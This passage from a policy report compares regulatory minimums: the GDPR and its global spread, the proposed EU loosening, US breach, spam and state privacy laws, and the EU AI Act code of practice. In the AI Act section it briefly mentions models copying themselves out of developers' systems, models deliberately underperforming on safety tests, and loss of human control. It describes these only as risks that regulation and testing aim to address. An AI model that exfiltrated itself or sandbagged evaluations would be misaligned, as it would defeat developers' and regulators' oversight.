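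Most of this was already law. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes the GDPR as extending and refining a 1995 directive. The penalties changed much more. Maximum fines had ranged from €12,000 to €600,000 depending on the country, and the GDPR raised them to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The GDPR's minimum standard was therefore well above common practice but fairly close to what the older law had required.

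Within the EU, the regulation is closer to a maximum than a minimum for national law. It binds companies directly in every member state, and national parliaments may add stricter rules only where its text allows, as it does for employees' data. No agency can tighten the text, because any change needs a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments.

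The regulation also reaches many foreign companies. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, set out the four possible combinations of user and website:

| | Website in the EU | Website outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| User in the EU | GDPR applies | GDPR applies if the site targets or monitors people in the EU |
| User outside the EU | GDPR applies | GDPR does not apply |

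The regulation legally binds an American shop that sells to French customers, whatever the shop's production costs. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that people use "the Brussels effect" loosely to cover this legal reach as well as voluntary adoption by companies and copying by other governments. De facto spread, in the strict sense, can occur only when a website outside the EU deals with a user outside the EU.

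### What happened to online tracking

When a browser opens a news page, it usually also fetches material from other companies, such as an advertisement or a visitor counter. Each request can let the outside company recognise the reader, often through a cookie, a small file it stores in the browser. Peukert and colleagues counted these requests on more than 110,000 websites from May 2017, a year before the GDPR took effect, to November 2018, six months after.

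The websites contacted fewer outside domains as soon as the regulation applied. Websites outside the EU that served people outside the EU did too, although the GDPR did not bind them. Less popular sites made the largest cuts. The number of outside domains then resumed growing at its old pace, but the use of outside companies' cookies stayed lower. The decline was larger for vendors that disclosed collecting personal data, so the sites seem to have cut back most on what the regulation was meant to limit.

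The change outside the EU fits the Brussels effect, but it may have other causes. In 2018 nobody knew how regulators would decide whether a foreign site "targeted" Europeans, so an American site with a few European readers may have removed trackers as a precaution. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political consultancy's use of Facebook data, broke two months before the regulation took effect and may also have made websites everywhere more careful.

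*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) found less evidence that the regulation's effects spread beyond the EU. Its cleanest comparison was between EU users of EU publishers and American users of non-EU publishers. If non-EU publishers had made the same changes for American users, this comparison would have shown little effect. But it showed the clearest effect, and two other comparisons showed weaker ones, which suggests that the GDPR mainly changed how EU publishers treated EU users. Some spread could still have occurred alongside that larger change.

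Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 leading websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after the GDPR took effect, these sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology vendors for EU residents. The number of advertising vendors fell most, from an average of 4.35 per site to 3.29, according to MediaPost's report on an early draft.

By the end of 2018 the overall decline had disappeared. Ordinary growth may explain part of the recovery, but reversing a 15 percent cut in seven months requires growth of more than 2 percent a month, so some sites had probably resumed using vendors they had dropped. The decline lasted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators examined most closely. Like the American paper mills, websites seem to have done more when they expected enforcement.

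The regulation also changed who collected the data. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors than smaller ones, and Johnson and colleagues measured a 17 percent rise in market concentration, which had also faded by the end of the year. Peukert and colleagues found that Google lost requests too, but relatively fewer than other vendors, so its market share grew. Websites that share legal responsibility for their vendors' conduct may well prefer vendors with large legal departments.

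### Why most American sites treat Europeans differently

Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) examined what companies promised to do with data, because what they actually do with it is hard to see from outside. Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. The analysis used software to compare the texts, along with a close reading of a smaller sample.

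Many American services rewrote their policies because of the GDPR, but only a small minority gave Americans the same protection as Europeans. Most of the companies that added European protections actively limited at least some of them to Europeans. Commentators often cited Google and Facebook, which had announced worldwide changes in spring 2018, as proof of the Brussels effect. Frankenreiter called those two companies "outliers, not the norm" in an article for ProMarket.

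Another hand-coded comparison found that 75 percent of firms with separate American and European websites used the same privacy policy on both. This need not contradict the earlier finding, because one policy can contain two levels of protection, for example in a section headed "Your rights if you live in the European Union". The tracking evidence can also be consistent with Frankenreiter's, since a website may remove a tracker for everybody and still let only Europeans demand that it delete their data.

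The main reason for these results is probably that websites can easily separate users by country. A site can usually tell a visitor's country from their internet address and show a different page based on it. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers on the day the GDPR took effect. For many websites, then, the GDPR does not meet Bradford's condition of non-divisibility.

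Whether a company gains by applying the European rules to all its users also depends on how much their data is worth to it. Suppose a company has 100 million users outside Europe and would spend \$20 million a year on running two sets of rules. Applying the European rules everywhere saves it money only if it loses less than 20 cents a year in income from each of those users. A company that sells software subscriptions might lose almost nothing, while one that sells targeted advertising could lose far more.

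Until 2018, every Facebook user outside the United States and Canada had a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary. Because that subsidiary was in the EU, the GDPR would have protected even a user in Kenya. Before the regulation took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, about 70 percent of its total, to terms with its American parent company. Facebook said it would offer the same privacy controls everywhere, but the users it moved lost their claim to European legal protection, and the company became free to withdraw the controls.

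Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide, including the rights to see, correct, delete and move their data. By September it reported that more than 5 million people had used its tools for exercising these rights, including over 2 million Americans. Search advertising brought in only about 6 percent of Microsoft's revenue that year, whereas nearly all of Facebook's came from advertising. Microsoft also sold cloud services to businesses that had to comply with the GDPR themselves, so it had to build many of the necessary systems anyway and could advertise its reputation for privacy.

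However, LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, moved its members outside Europe from Irish to American terms in the same month. So Microsoft granted rights voluntarily but, at least at LinkedIn, limited how many people could enforce them under European law. Facebook's approach was closer to this than the two announcements suggest.

Frankenreiter distinguishes companies that adopt a strict rule everywhere because running two systems costs too much from those that do so to attract customers or look responsible. Users' protection is more secure in the first case. A carmaker with one production line cannot easily go back to making dirtier cars for Texas. A company that extends privacy rights for its reputation can reverse the decision by editing a web page, although American regulators may punish it if it breaks its promise before withdrawing it.

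### Consent banners and compliance below the minimum

The cookie banner is the part of European privacy law that most people see. Since 2009 the ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law, has required websites to ask for consent before they store most cookies. The GDPR raised the standard for that consent, which must be a free, informed and active choice. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count.

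In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues tested how many of 680 popular British websites met this standard, using the banner designs they had collected from them. Each site used banner software from one of the five leading suppliers. To pass, a site had to ask for explicit consent, make refusing as easy as accepting and leave optional boxes unticked. Only 11.8 percent passed.

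Nouwens and colleagues also tested banner designs in an experiment with 40 people. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but the result shows why a site that depends on advertising would want to hide the button. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) adds that even an honest banner may overwhelm people, because it can name tens or hundreds of outside companies.

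In 2024 Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues at ETH Zurich published an automated test of about 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Of the sites that let visitors refuse cookies, 65.4 percent appeared to collect their data even after they had refused. Both this figure and the 11.8 percent show widespread violations of fairly simple rules, but they measure different things and so don't form a trend. *Before and after GDPR* compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the regulation and found little change in how many contained trackers.

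These sites operate below the legal minimum because the chance of a penalty is small for any one of them. Where regulators did act, companies responded quickly. In January 2022 the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because their sites made cookies harder to refuse than to accept. By April, Google had begun to introduce a "reject all" button in Europe. A regulator can examine the cookie banners of a few very large companies, but not those of a hundred thousand websites.

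### Laws modelled on Europe's

Other governments have copied European data protection law far more consistently than companies have applied it abroad by choice. Greenleaf's regular survey of the world's data privacy laws counted 120 countries with such a law in early 2017, the year before the GDPR took effect, and 172 in early 2025. Most of these countries had already legislated when the 1995 directive was the European model, so the GDPR does not explain all 172 laws. Some of these countries have since revised their laws to resemble the GDPR more closely.

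In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf regards the copying of European data protection law by other countries as one of the most significant forms of European influence, and does not attribute it to market forces. Exporters may lobby for such laws, as Bradford stresses, but the EU also rewards governments directly. If the Commission decides that a country protects personal data adequately, European companies can send data there without special contracts. A country that wants to process European customers' data therefore has reason to copy European law even if none of its companies ask for it.

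The copies vary in how closely they match the original. In 2012 Greenleaf found that data privacy laws outside Europe contained, on average, about seven of the ten main features that set the 1995 directive apart from weaker international guidelines. The GDPR added new requirements, which other countries have adopted selectively. Three large countries illustrate the range:

- Brazil's law follows the GDPR's structure closely, but limits fines to 2 percent of a company's Brazilian revenue and to 50 million reais, roughly \$10 million, for each violation.
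- China's law allows fines of up to 5 percent of annual revenue, more than the EU's. It has no regulator independent of the government.
- India's law lets the central government exempt its own agencies and gives people no right to move their data to another service.

The Commission's decisions suggest that close matches are uncommon. By early 2025 it had recognised 15 countries and territories as adequate, about a tenth of those that have privacy laws but are not themselves under the GDPR, and its decisions on Canada and the United States covered only some organisations. This count somewhat understates how many laws are similar, because the Commission assesses few countries at a time and gives priority to important trading partners. But the count of 172 laws clearly overstates how many people have something like European protection, especially as having a law is weak evidence that it is enforced.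 If two-thirds of sites with a refusal option can ignore the visitor's answer in the EU, compliance is unlikely to be better in countries with smaller regulators.

### The proposals to loosen the regulation

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a single bill amending several EU digital laws, including the GDPR. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* summarises the main changes. The most far-reaching one would narrow the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with code numbers and sends the records to a software company that cannot work out who the patients are. Under the proposal, the records would no longer be personal data in the company's hands, so the GDPR would not restrict what the company did with them.

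The Commission also wanted to let companies train and operate AI systems on personal data under the GDPR's "legitimate interest" ground, subject to conditions. A company that relies on this ground does not need people's consent but must show that its interest outweighs theirs. Other changes would exempt more kinds of cookie from consent and let people save their choice in the browser instead of answering a banner on every site.

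Member states opposed the new definition from February 2026 on. Europe's data protection authorities also objected, and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises the EU institutions' own use of data, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council kept the existing definition when it agreed its position on October 21 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). It also added rules on pseudonymised data, which are records like the hospital's in which codes replace names.

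The Council was more willing to loosen the rules for AI. Its text would let developers train AI models on sensitive data, such as health records, if they apply safeguards, and it clarifies the legal ground for using other personal data. The Austrian privacy group noyb attacked this as "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also judged that the Council wanted to make data easier to use in most cases, often at the expense of privacy. The Irish government, which led the Council's talks, said the package would cut compliance costs and make European companies more competitive.

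Parliament has to agree its own position before final negotiations can start. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members drafting it, said in July that the reform should not change the definition of personal data (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). Members tabled over a thousand amendments on privacy. In early December the talks paused because the European People's Party, the largest group, was split, according to the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*. By then Parliament had already approved a simplification of the AI Act.

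The pressure to weaken the GDPR comes from within the EU, whereas California has mostly had to defend its car standards against the federal government. The European Commission, which proposed the GDPR in 2012, now proposes to relax it, largely to help the AI industry, which barely existed then. Member states have so far rejected the largest proposed reduction, and every change needs a majority in both the Council and Parliament, which makes the rules as slow to loosen as to tighten. But the Commission and the Council both want looser rules for AI developers, so some loosening is likely if Parliament ends its deadlock.

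If the EU loosened the GDPR, companies that already run separate terms for Europeans could relax them as soon as the new text applied. Foreign legislatures that copied the stricter version would have to pass new laws to loosen their own rules, and the EU would have little reason to withdraw its recognition from a country for protecting data better than the EU does.

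## American privacy law: breach notices, spam and state privacy acts

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so many of its rules on personal data come from the states. California set demanding standards for data breaches, commercial email and consumers' general rights over their data. Other states copied its breach law and added to it. Congress overrode California's email law before it took effect. Other states also followed California in passing general privacy laws, but they mostly adopted a weaker version that technology companies had helped to write.

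### Breach notices

California's breach law, which took effect in July 2003, requires organisations to tell Californians when an unauthorised person has probably acquired sensitive information about them, such as a name together with a credit card number. Few companies had disclosed such breaches voluntarily before then.

The duty to notify people of a breach depends on where the customer lives, so a company can comply one state at a time. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses, notified about 35,000 Californians. It notified roughly 110,000 people elsewhere only after other states' attorneys general protested. Legislatures then moved quickly, and 45 states had breach laws by the end of 2009. Inside Privacy records that South Dakota and Alabama were the last states to pass them, in 2018.

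Some states' copies of the law were weaker. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) reports that at least 25 states required notice whenever an outsider had probably acquired the data, but others required it only if the breach was likely to harm consumers. The maximum penalty was \$10,000 in Arizona and \$500,000 in Florida.

Later state laws added duties that California's original law lacked. Colorado set a 30-day deadline in 2018, matching Florida's. According to Haynes Boone, Alabama allowed 45 days and South Dakota 60, and both required companies to notify the state attorney general of larger breaches. Alabama's law also required companies to take "reasonable security measures", which ZwillGen (2018) considered fairly robust. California adopted a 30-day deadline that took effect in 2026. These additions rarely conflict, because a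 company that meets the shortest deadline also meets the others.

Romanosky and colleagues measured the effect using identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), counted by state for every half-year from 2002 to 2009. Counting breaches would have been misleading, because companies disclose more breaches once a law requires it. Like Hotz and Xiao's child-care study, this one relied on changes within states, after allowing for nationwide trends.

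Romanosky and colleagues found that state breach notification laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. Corporate breaches caused at most 35 percent of the identity thefts whose origin was known, so the reduction in all identity theft was probably closer to 2 percent. Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an earlier version of the study, covering 2002 to 2007, also put the effect at 2 percent.

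This method could miss part of the benefit. If California's law led a national company to improve its security, customers in every state gained, and the study would count the improvement as part of the nationwide trend. The complaint data are also incomplete, because many victims never report the crime. In one survey, 56 percent of victims did not know how the thief had got their information. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still describes the laws' effectiveness as "far from settled". The breach laws are stronger evidence that a legal minimum can keep rising than that this particular minimum achieved much.

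### Spam

In late 2003 more than half of all email was spam, and 36 states had passed laws against it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2003). That September, Governor Gray Davis of California signed what many considered the toughest of these laws. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *California bans spam, but law may be challenged* (2003) explains that advertisers would need prior consent, known as opting in, to email Californians, and that individuals could sue those who emailed without it. The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2004.

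An email address does not normally show where its owner lives, so a marketer with a million addresses could not have picked out the Californians. It would have had to seek consent from almost everyone or risk being sued. The law therefore met Bradford's condition of non-divisibility much better than the GDPR does for websites.

Companies turned to Congress. On December 16, sixteen days before California's law was due to take effect, President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act. Industry supported the act mainly because it displaced state laws, according to FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes* (2003), which called California's law "alarmingly broad".

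CAN-SPAM lets a business email anyone without permission until that person opts out. Each message must include a postal address and a free way to unsubscribe, and the sender has ten business days to honour a request. State attorneys general had opposed the bill, saying it had too many loopholes and would be hard to enforce. States kept only the power to prohibit false or deceptive email.

The opt-out rule is still in force. The FTC reviewed its regulations under the act in 2019 and left them unchanged. Established companies generally adopted the unsubscribe link and kept sending email. By 2012 the average consumer received 25 or more promotional emails a week, according to a newspaper report cited in Snell & Wilmer's *California's Anti-Spam Statute*.

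Criminal senders ignored the act, and spam's share of email climbed to around 90 percent by the end of the decade. It later fell, largely because filters improved and investigators shut down networks of hijacked computers. California's law would have done little to stop senders who hide their identity, but it would have changed lawful marketing by requiring companies to get permission before emailing people. The EU adopted a similar consent rule for most marketing email to individuals at about the same time, so the idea was workable.

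State law has continued to develop where Congress left room. Washington state prohibits misleading subject lines, and lawsuits multiplied after a court applied the ban to false claims about how long a sale would last. Faegre Drinker describes a case against Nike in which a federal court, in January 2026, rejected the argument that CAN-SPAM displaced the Washington law. No state can revive California's consent rule unless Congress changes CAN-SPAM.

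### California's general privacy act

California's legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018, under threat of a ballot measure. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a privacy law before the voters, and withdrew the measure once the legislature acted. Since January 2020, Californians have been able to see the personal data a company holds about them, have it deleted and tell the company not to sell it.

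Amazon had opposed the bill. In an internal document quoted in Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021), the company wrote, "We strongly prefer no regulation," and said it would try to narrow any requirements it could not prevent. After the law passed, Amazon began letting customers throughout the United States request their data. This looks like de facto spread, although giving customers a copy of their data costs a company less than no longer using it.

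In November 2020 California's voters approved another of Mactaggart's measures, Proposition 24, which expanded the act and created a privacy agency. Legislators can amend the act by simple majority, but only if the change is consistent with its purpose of protecting privacy. Weakening it would require another popular vote. California law therefore makes the act easier to strengthen than to weaken, though Congress could override it.

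Californians' right to stop the sale of their personal data proved hard to use. In 2020 Consumer Reports asked 543 Californians to try it with 214 data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people they usually have no dealings with. Most sites had three testers, and on about two-fifths of the sites at least one tester could not find the required "Do Not Sell" link. Some of those links may have been there, but the right does little for people who cannot find them.

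Users can exercise this right more easily by turning on one browser setting, which signals every site they visit not to sell their data. California required companies to honour these signals, and in 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid \$1.2 million to settle accusations that it had, among other things, ignored them. Twelve states now have such a requirement, covering 80 million people, according to *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026), given to Congress for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). From 2027 California will also require browsers to include the setting.

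### The Virginia model

Most states did not start from California's text. In 2019 lobbyists for Amazon, Comcast, Microsoft and other companies pressed Washington state to weaken a privacy bill. The bill failed, but it became the model that industry recommended to other states. Virginia passed a version in 2021, after an Amazon lobbyist gave the text to its sponsor. Reuters reported that Amazon wrote the bill and had increased its political donations in Virginia tenfold over five years. Amazon called the story's premise flawed and said it preferred a national law to a patchwork of state ones.

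Virginia's law also lets people see and delete their data and refuse its sale. But a company could collect almost anything it disclosed in its privacy policy, and a person who wanted to remove their data from the market had to write to each company separately. California now lets its residents send one deletion request to every registered data broker.

The Markup (2022) counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working for large technology companies and their trade groups in 31 states that considered privacy bills in 2021 and 2022. Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah all passed versions of Virginia's law. Kentucky state senator Whitney Westerfield, who had tried for years to pass a stronger bill, later told Vermont legislators that everyone had recommended Virginia's law and "no one could explain why".

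In states led by Democrats, lobbyists more often recommended Connecticut's 2022 law, which resembles Virginia's but includes the browser signal. Industry groups told legislators that unusual definitions would confuse consumers and raise costs. That is a fair argument for common definitions, but not for a common level of protection. Two states can define a "sale" of data identically even if one bans the sale of health records and the other allows it.

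EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund (2025) graded the 19 state privacy laws in place at the end of 2024. California received a B+ with 69 points, and no state received an A. Nine states failed, including Virginia with 11 points and all six that had adopted its model. The table groups the scores by the year each state first passed its law.

| Year | Number of laws | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
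|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 69 | California, 69 | – |
| 2021 | 2 | 26.5 | Colorado, 42 | Virginia, 11 |
| 2022 | 2 | 14 | Connecticut, 22 | Utah, 6 |
| 2023 | 7 | 16.7 | Oregon, 31 | Iowa, 4 |
| 2024 | 7 | 27.1 | Maryland, 52 | Kentucky and Nebraska, 14 |

Both organisations campaign for strict privacy laws and give points for the provisions they want. An industry group would grade differently, but it would have trouble arguing that Iowa's law is as strict as California's. The 18 later laws average about 22 points, less than a third of California's score.

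California's privacy act, the first of its kind, spread to other states in a weaker form. It led other legislatures to conclude that they needed a privacy law, and companies that had failed to stop it then supplied a milder substitute. Recent privacy legislation "caught us by surprise", according to an Amazon document. By the time most other states took up the subject, the industry had a draft ready. Breach laws had been weakened less as other states copied them, perhaps because a company pays for notices only after a breach, while limits on data collection can reduce its advertising income every day.

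However, Utah and Iowa might otherwise have passed no law at all, and even a weak act gave residents new rights. The Virginia model also hasn't stopped states from going further. No state passed its first general privacy act in 2025, but nine amended theirs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Connecticut's attorney general called the state's limit on data collection an "exploitable standard" and recommended Maryland's stricter one, which lets a company collect only what it reasonably needs to provide the product a customer requested. Virginia itself has banned the sale of some sensitive data. In June 2026 Vermont became the 23rd state with a general privacy act, and its law is among the broadest.

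### Three attempts at a federal law

Maryland took much of its limit on data collection from a bill that Congress never passed. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. The bill would have displaced most state privacy acts, but it included strict limits on data collection, protections against discrimination and a right for individuals to sue. EPIC disliked the preemption but supported the bill because it judged the bill's rules stronger than most of the state rules they would replace.

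California's leaders rejected that trade. Maynard Nexsen's *The SECURE Data Act* reports that the state's privacy agency has urged Congress to set a floor instead of a ceiling. Nancy Pelosi, a Californian and then Speaker of the House, said the 2022 bill did not guarantee the same essential protections as her state's law. The full House never voted on the bill.

In 2024 Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, proposed the American Privacy Rights Act, with many of the same provisions. It stalled before any committee could amend and approve it. Mondaq names preemption and private lawsuits as the two issues that have blocked each federal attempt, but EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund blame disagreements over the 2024 bill's anti-discrimination rules. Settling the preemption dispute alone might therefore not have saved the bill.

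House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. It would bar states from enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", wording much like that of the airline and fuel economy statutes. Paul, Weiss describes the effect as a ceiling. The bill leaves out the private lawsuits and the stricter limits on data collection that had made the 2022 bill acceptable to EPIC. It would not require companies to honour browser signals, but would give the Secretary of Commerce three years to report on whether such signals are feasible.

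At a June hearing on a federal privacy bill, Representative Gus Bilirakis said that Americans' protection now "depends entirely on which state they're in", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). The bill would give new rights to people in states without a general privacy act. Democrats answered that it would end Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data and California's one-step deletion, and would invalidate state breach notification laws. Hawaii's consumer protection office also objected, even though the state has no general privacy act. It argued that a federal ceiling would keep the state from responding to new technologies, as Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reports.

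Fitzgerald told the hearing that the bill was weaker than the weakest state law. Mondaq calls it "at best pretty middle of the road", and Hunton (2026) finds that it mostly follows the framework that most states with privacy acts have adopted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* treats this as a strength, saying that over 2,500 state legislators of both parties have supported the approach. Many of them had voted for versions of the model that industry promoted after losing in California. The Chamber now cites their support in favor of a federal ceiling that would also displace California's act.

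Fitzgerald also listed eight federal privacy laws, including those on video rentals and drivers' records, and said they let states go further but had not led to a wave of state legislation. If so, a federal minimum need not create a costly patchwork of state laws. But it also suggests that states may seldom go beyond a federal minimum, as many do not under the pollution laws.

The House had not held a recorded vote on the SECURE Data Act by August, when LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) listed only its referral to committee. In October, Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) described the disputes over preemption and private lawsuits as unresolved. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

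## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU has had a general law on AI, the AI Act, since 2024. Most of the Act regulates particular uses of AI. It bans a few and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products like ChatGPT. Developers have had to follow this chapter since August 2, 2025. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce it a year later.

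### Two levels of duty

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than $10^{23}$ computing operations to train. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) lists four duties for the developer of such a model: keeping technical documentation, informing companies that build on the model, adopting a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two.

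*Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives developers of models with "systemic risk" four more duties. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American frontier laws.

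The threshold is a fixed number, so it covers more models as developers use more computing power. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules assumed only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission is reviewing the threshold.

According to a European Commission explanation, systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. As the most advanced models improve, an older model could fall outside this definition without having become any safer.

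### From risk identification to release

Article 55 doesn't say how to test a model or how much risk is too much. The code of practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, offers companies a way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out a procedure for signatories to follow before releasing a model:

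1. Identify the risks. Every company must consider help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and mass manipulation. It must also look for other risks and write scenarios of how each could cause harm.
2. Analyse them. The company tests the model, trying at least as hard as a real attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities. Independent evaluators normally have to test it too. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
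3. Compare the results with its own limits. The company's safety framework divides each risk into tiers based on what a model can do, and explains when the risk is acceptable. The company must leave a margin for mistakes in testing.
4. Release the model, or reduce the risk and repeat. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards and go through the procedure again before it proceeds.

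Suppose a developer's second tier for biological risk covers models that could guide a beginner through a known recipe for a weapon, and its safety framework allows release at that tier only with filters that block such requests. A new model scores just below the tier. Since tests can miss abilities, the safety margin may require the developer to treat it as a second-tier model. The developer would then add the filters, have people try to get around them and estimate the remaining risk again.

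The company must send the AI Office a report justifying its decision by the time it releases the model, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. Afterwards it updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

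The company chooses the tiers and decides which risks are acceptable, so the code has some of the weakness that ARI found in SB 53. A cautious company and a reckless one could follow the same procedure and reach opposite decisions about similar models. But the reckless one would have to defend its reasoning to a regulator that can order changes.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. None of the large Chinese developers is on the list. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and their copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

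Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that non-signatories have to show compliance in some other way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's. The code is therefore the natural standard of comparison even for companies that don't sign it. The FAQ adds that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

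### The code and existing practice

Stelling and co-authors (2025) compared each safety measure in the code's third draft with what companies had already published. They searched the safety frameworks, model reports and similar documents of more than a dozen companies, and found relevant passages from at least five for most of the measures. The draft was therefore close to what several leading developers had already promised in writing. The comparison cannot show that they kept those promises, and a relevant passage may be much weaker than the measure itself.

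The gap between the code and existing practice was wider for companies that had promised less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the final code with the practice of eight developers that November. It listed safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

The code also required more of the leading companies in some details, such as outside testing. A company must let qualified independent evaluators test a model unless it resembles one already considered safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. The evaluators should also get a version with as few safeguards as possible, because they may not see what a model can do if it refuses dangerous requests. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In April 2025 the Financial Times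 had reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models.

The code sets a more definite minimum for security. A company must protect unreleased models against criminals roughly as capable as ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also guard against its own employees and models that try to copy themselves out of its systems. This minimum does not include defence against a foreign intelligence service, although a company must consider any other attackers it expects.

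AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary, predicted that the code would push developers towards measurably safer practices. A template safety framework from METR (2025), a research group that evaluates frontier models, gives some reason to doubt this. Any developer could adapt the template to the new legal requirements, but METR warned that it did not believe the document was state of the art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels. If a company adopted the template and went no further, that would be a clear case of a cap in practice. The company might not satisfy the AI Office, however, because the code requires a framework to be state of the art.

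### A minimum that moves with the leaders

The code repeatedly requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond the best practice that developers already accept. Unlike the EPA's limits on industrial wastewater, this standard can rise without anyone rewriting the code.

A laboratory might find a reliable way to detect models that deliberately do badly on safety tests. Once that method counts as state of the art, every signatory has to use something at least as good. The minimum would then rise soon after leading practice does, provided the AI Office notices the method and insists on it.

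The laboratory that invented the method might prefer to keep quiet about it. If the test takes three months, publishing it could oblige the laboratory to run it on every later model, even when a competitor is about to release one. Carmakers had the same reason to hold back when NHTSA based truck standards on their own projections. But the laboratory also has reasons to publish. It has already paid to develop the method, so a requirement may cost its rivals more, and its researchers want credit for their work.

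Signatories must also give the AI Office their full frameworks and detailed test results, which makes it harder for them to hide methods they already use. This requirement does little to stop a company from deciding not to develop a method.

The code's moving standard, the state of the art, applies more directly to measuring risk than to reducing it. Model evaluations, risk modelling and tests of safeguards must be at least state of the art, while safeguards must be "appropriate" and security "adequate". The code's introduction adds that appropriate measures will often have to reach the state of the art, but it allows a less advanced method that can conclusively rule out the risk. Companies could therefore improve their measurement of risks faster than their protection against them, while still deciding for themselves how much risk to accept.

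The security commitment can loosen on its own. It exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing something worse than what is freely available. But as downloadable models improve, more of the other models become exempt.

### Lighter treatment for familiar models

The code requires less of a company whose new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the code was published, or if its developer has completed the full risk assessment and sent the report to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the reference model and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

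The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk. It must not create a materially different way for harm to occur or have weaker safeguards that increase the risk. If it qualifies, the company can skip independent evaluation before release, the six-monthly updates and the public summary of its report.

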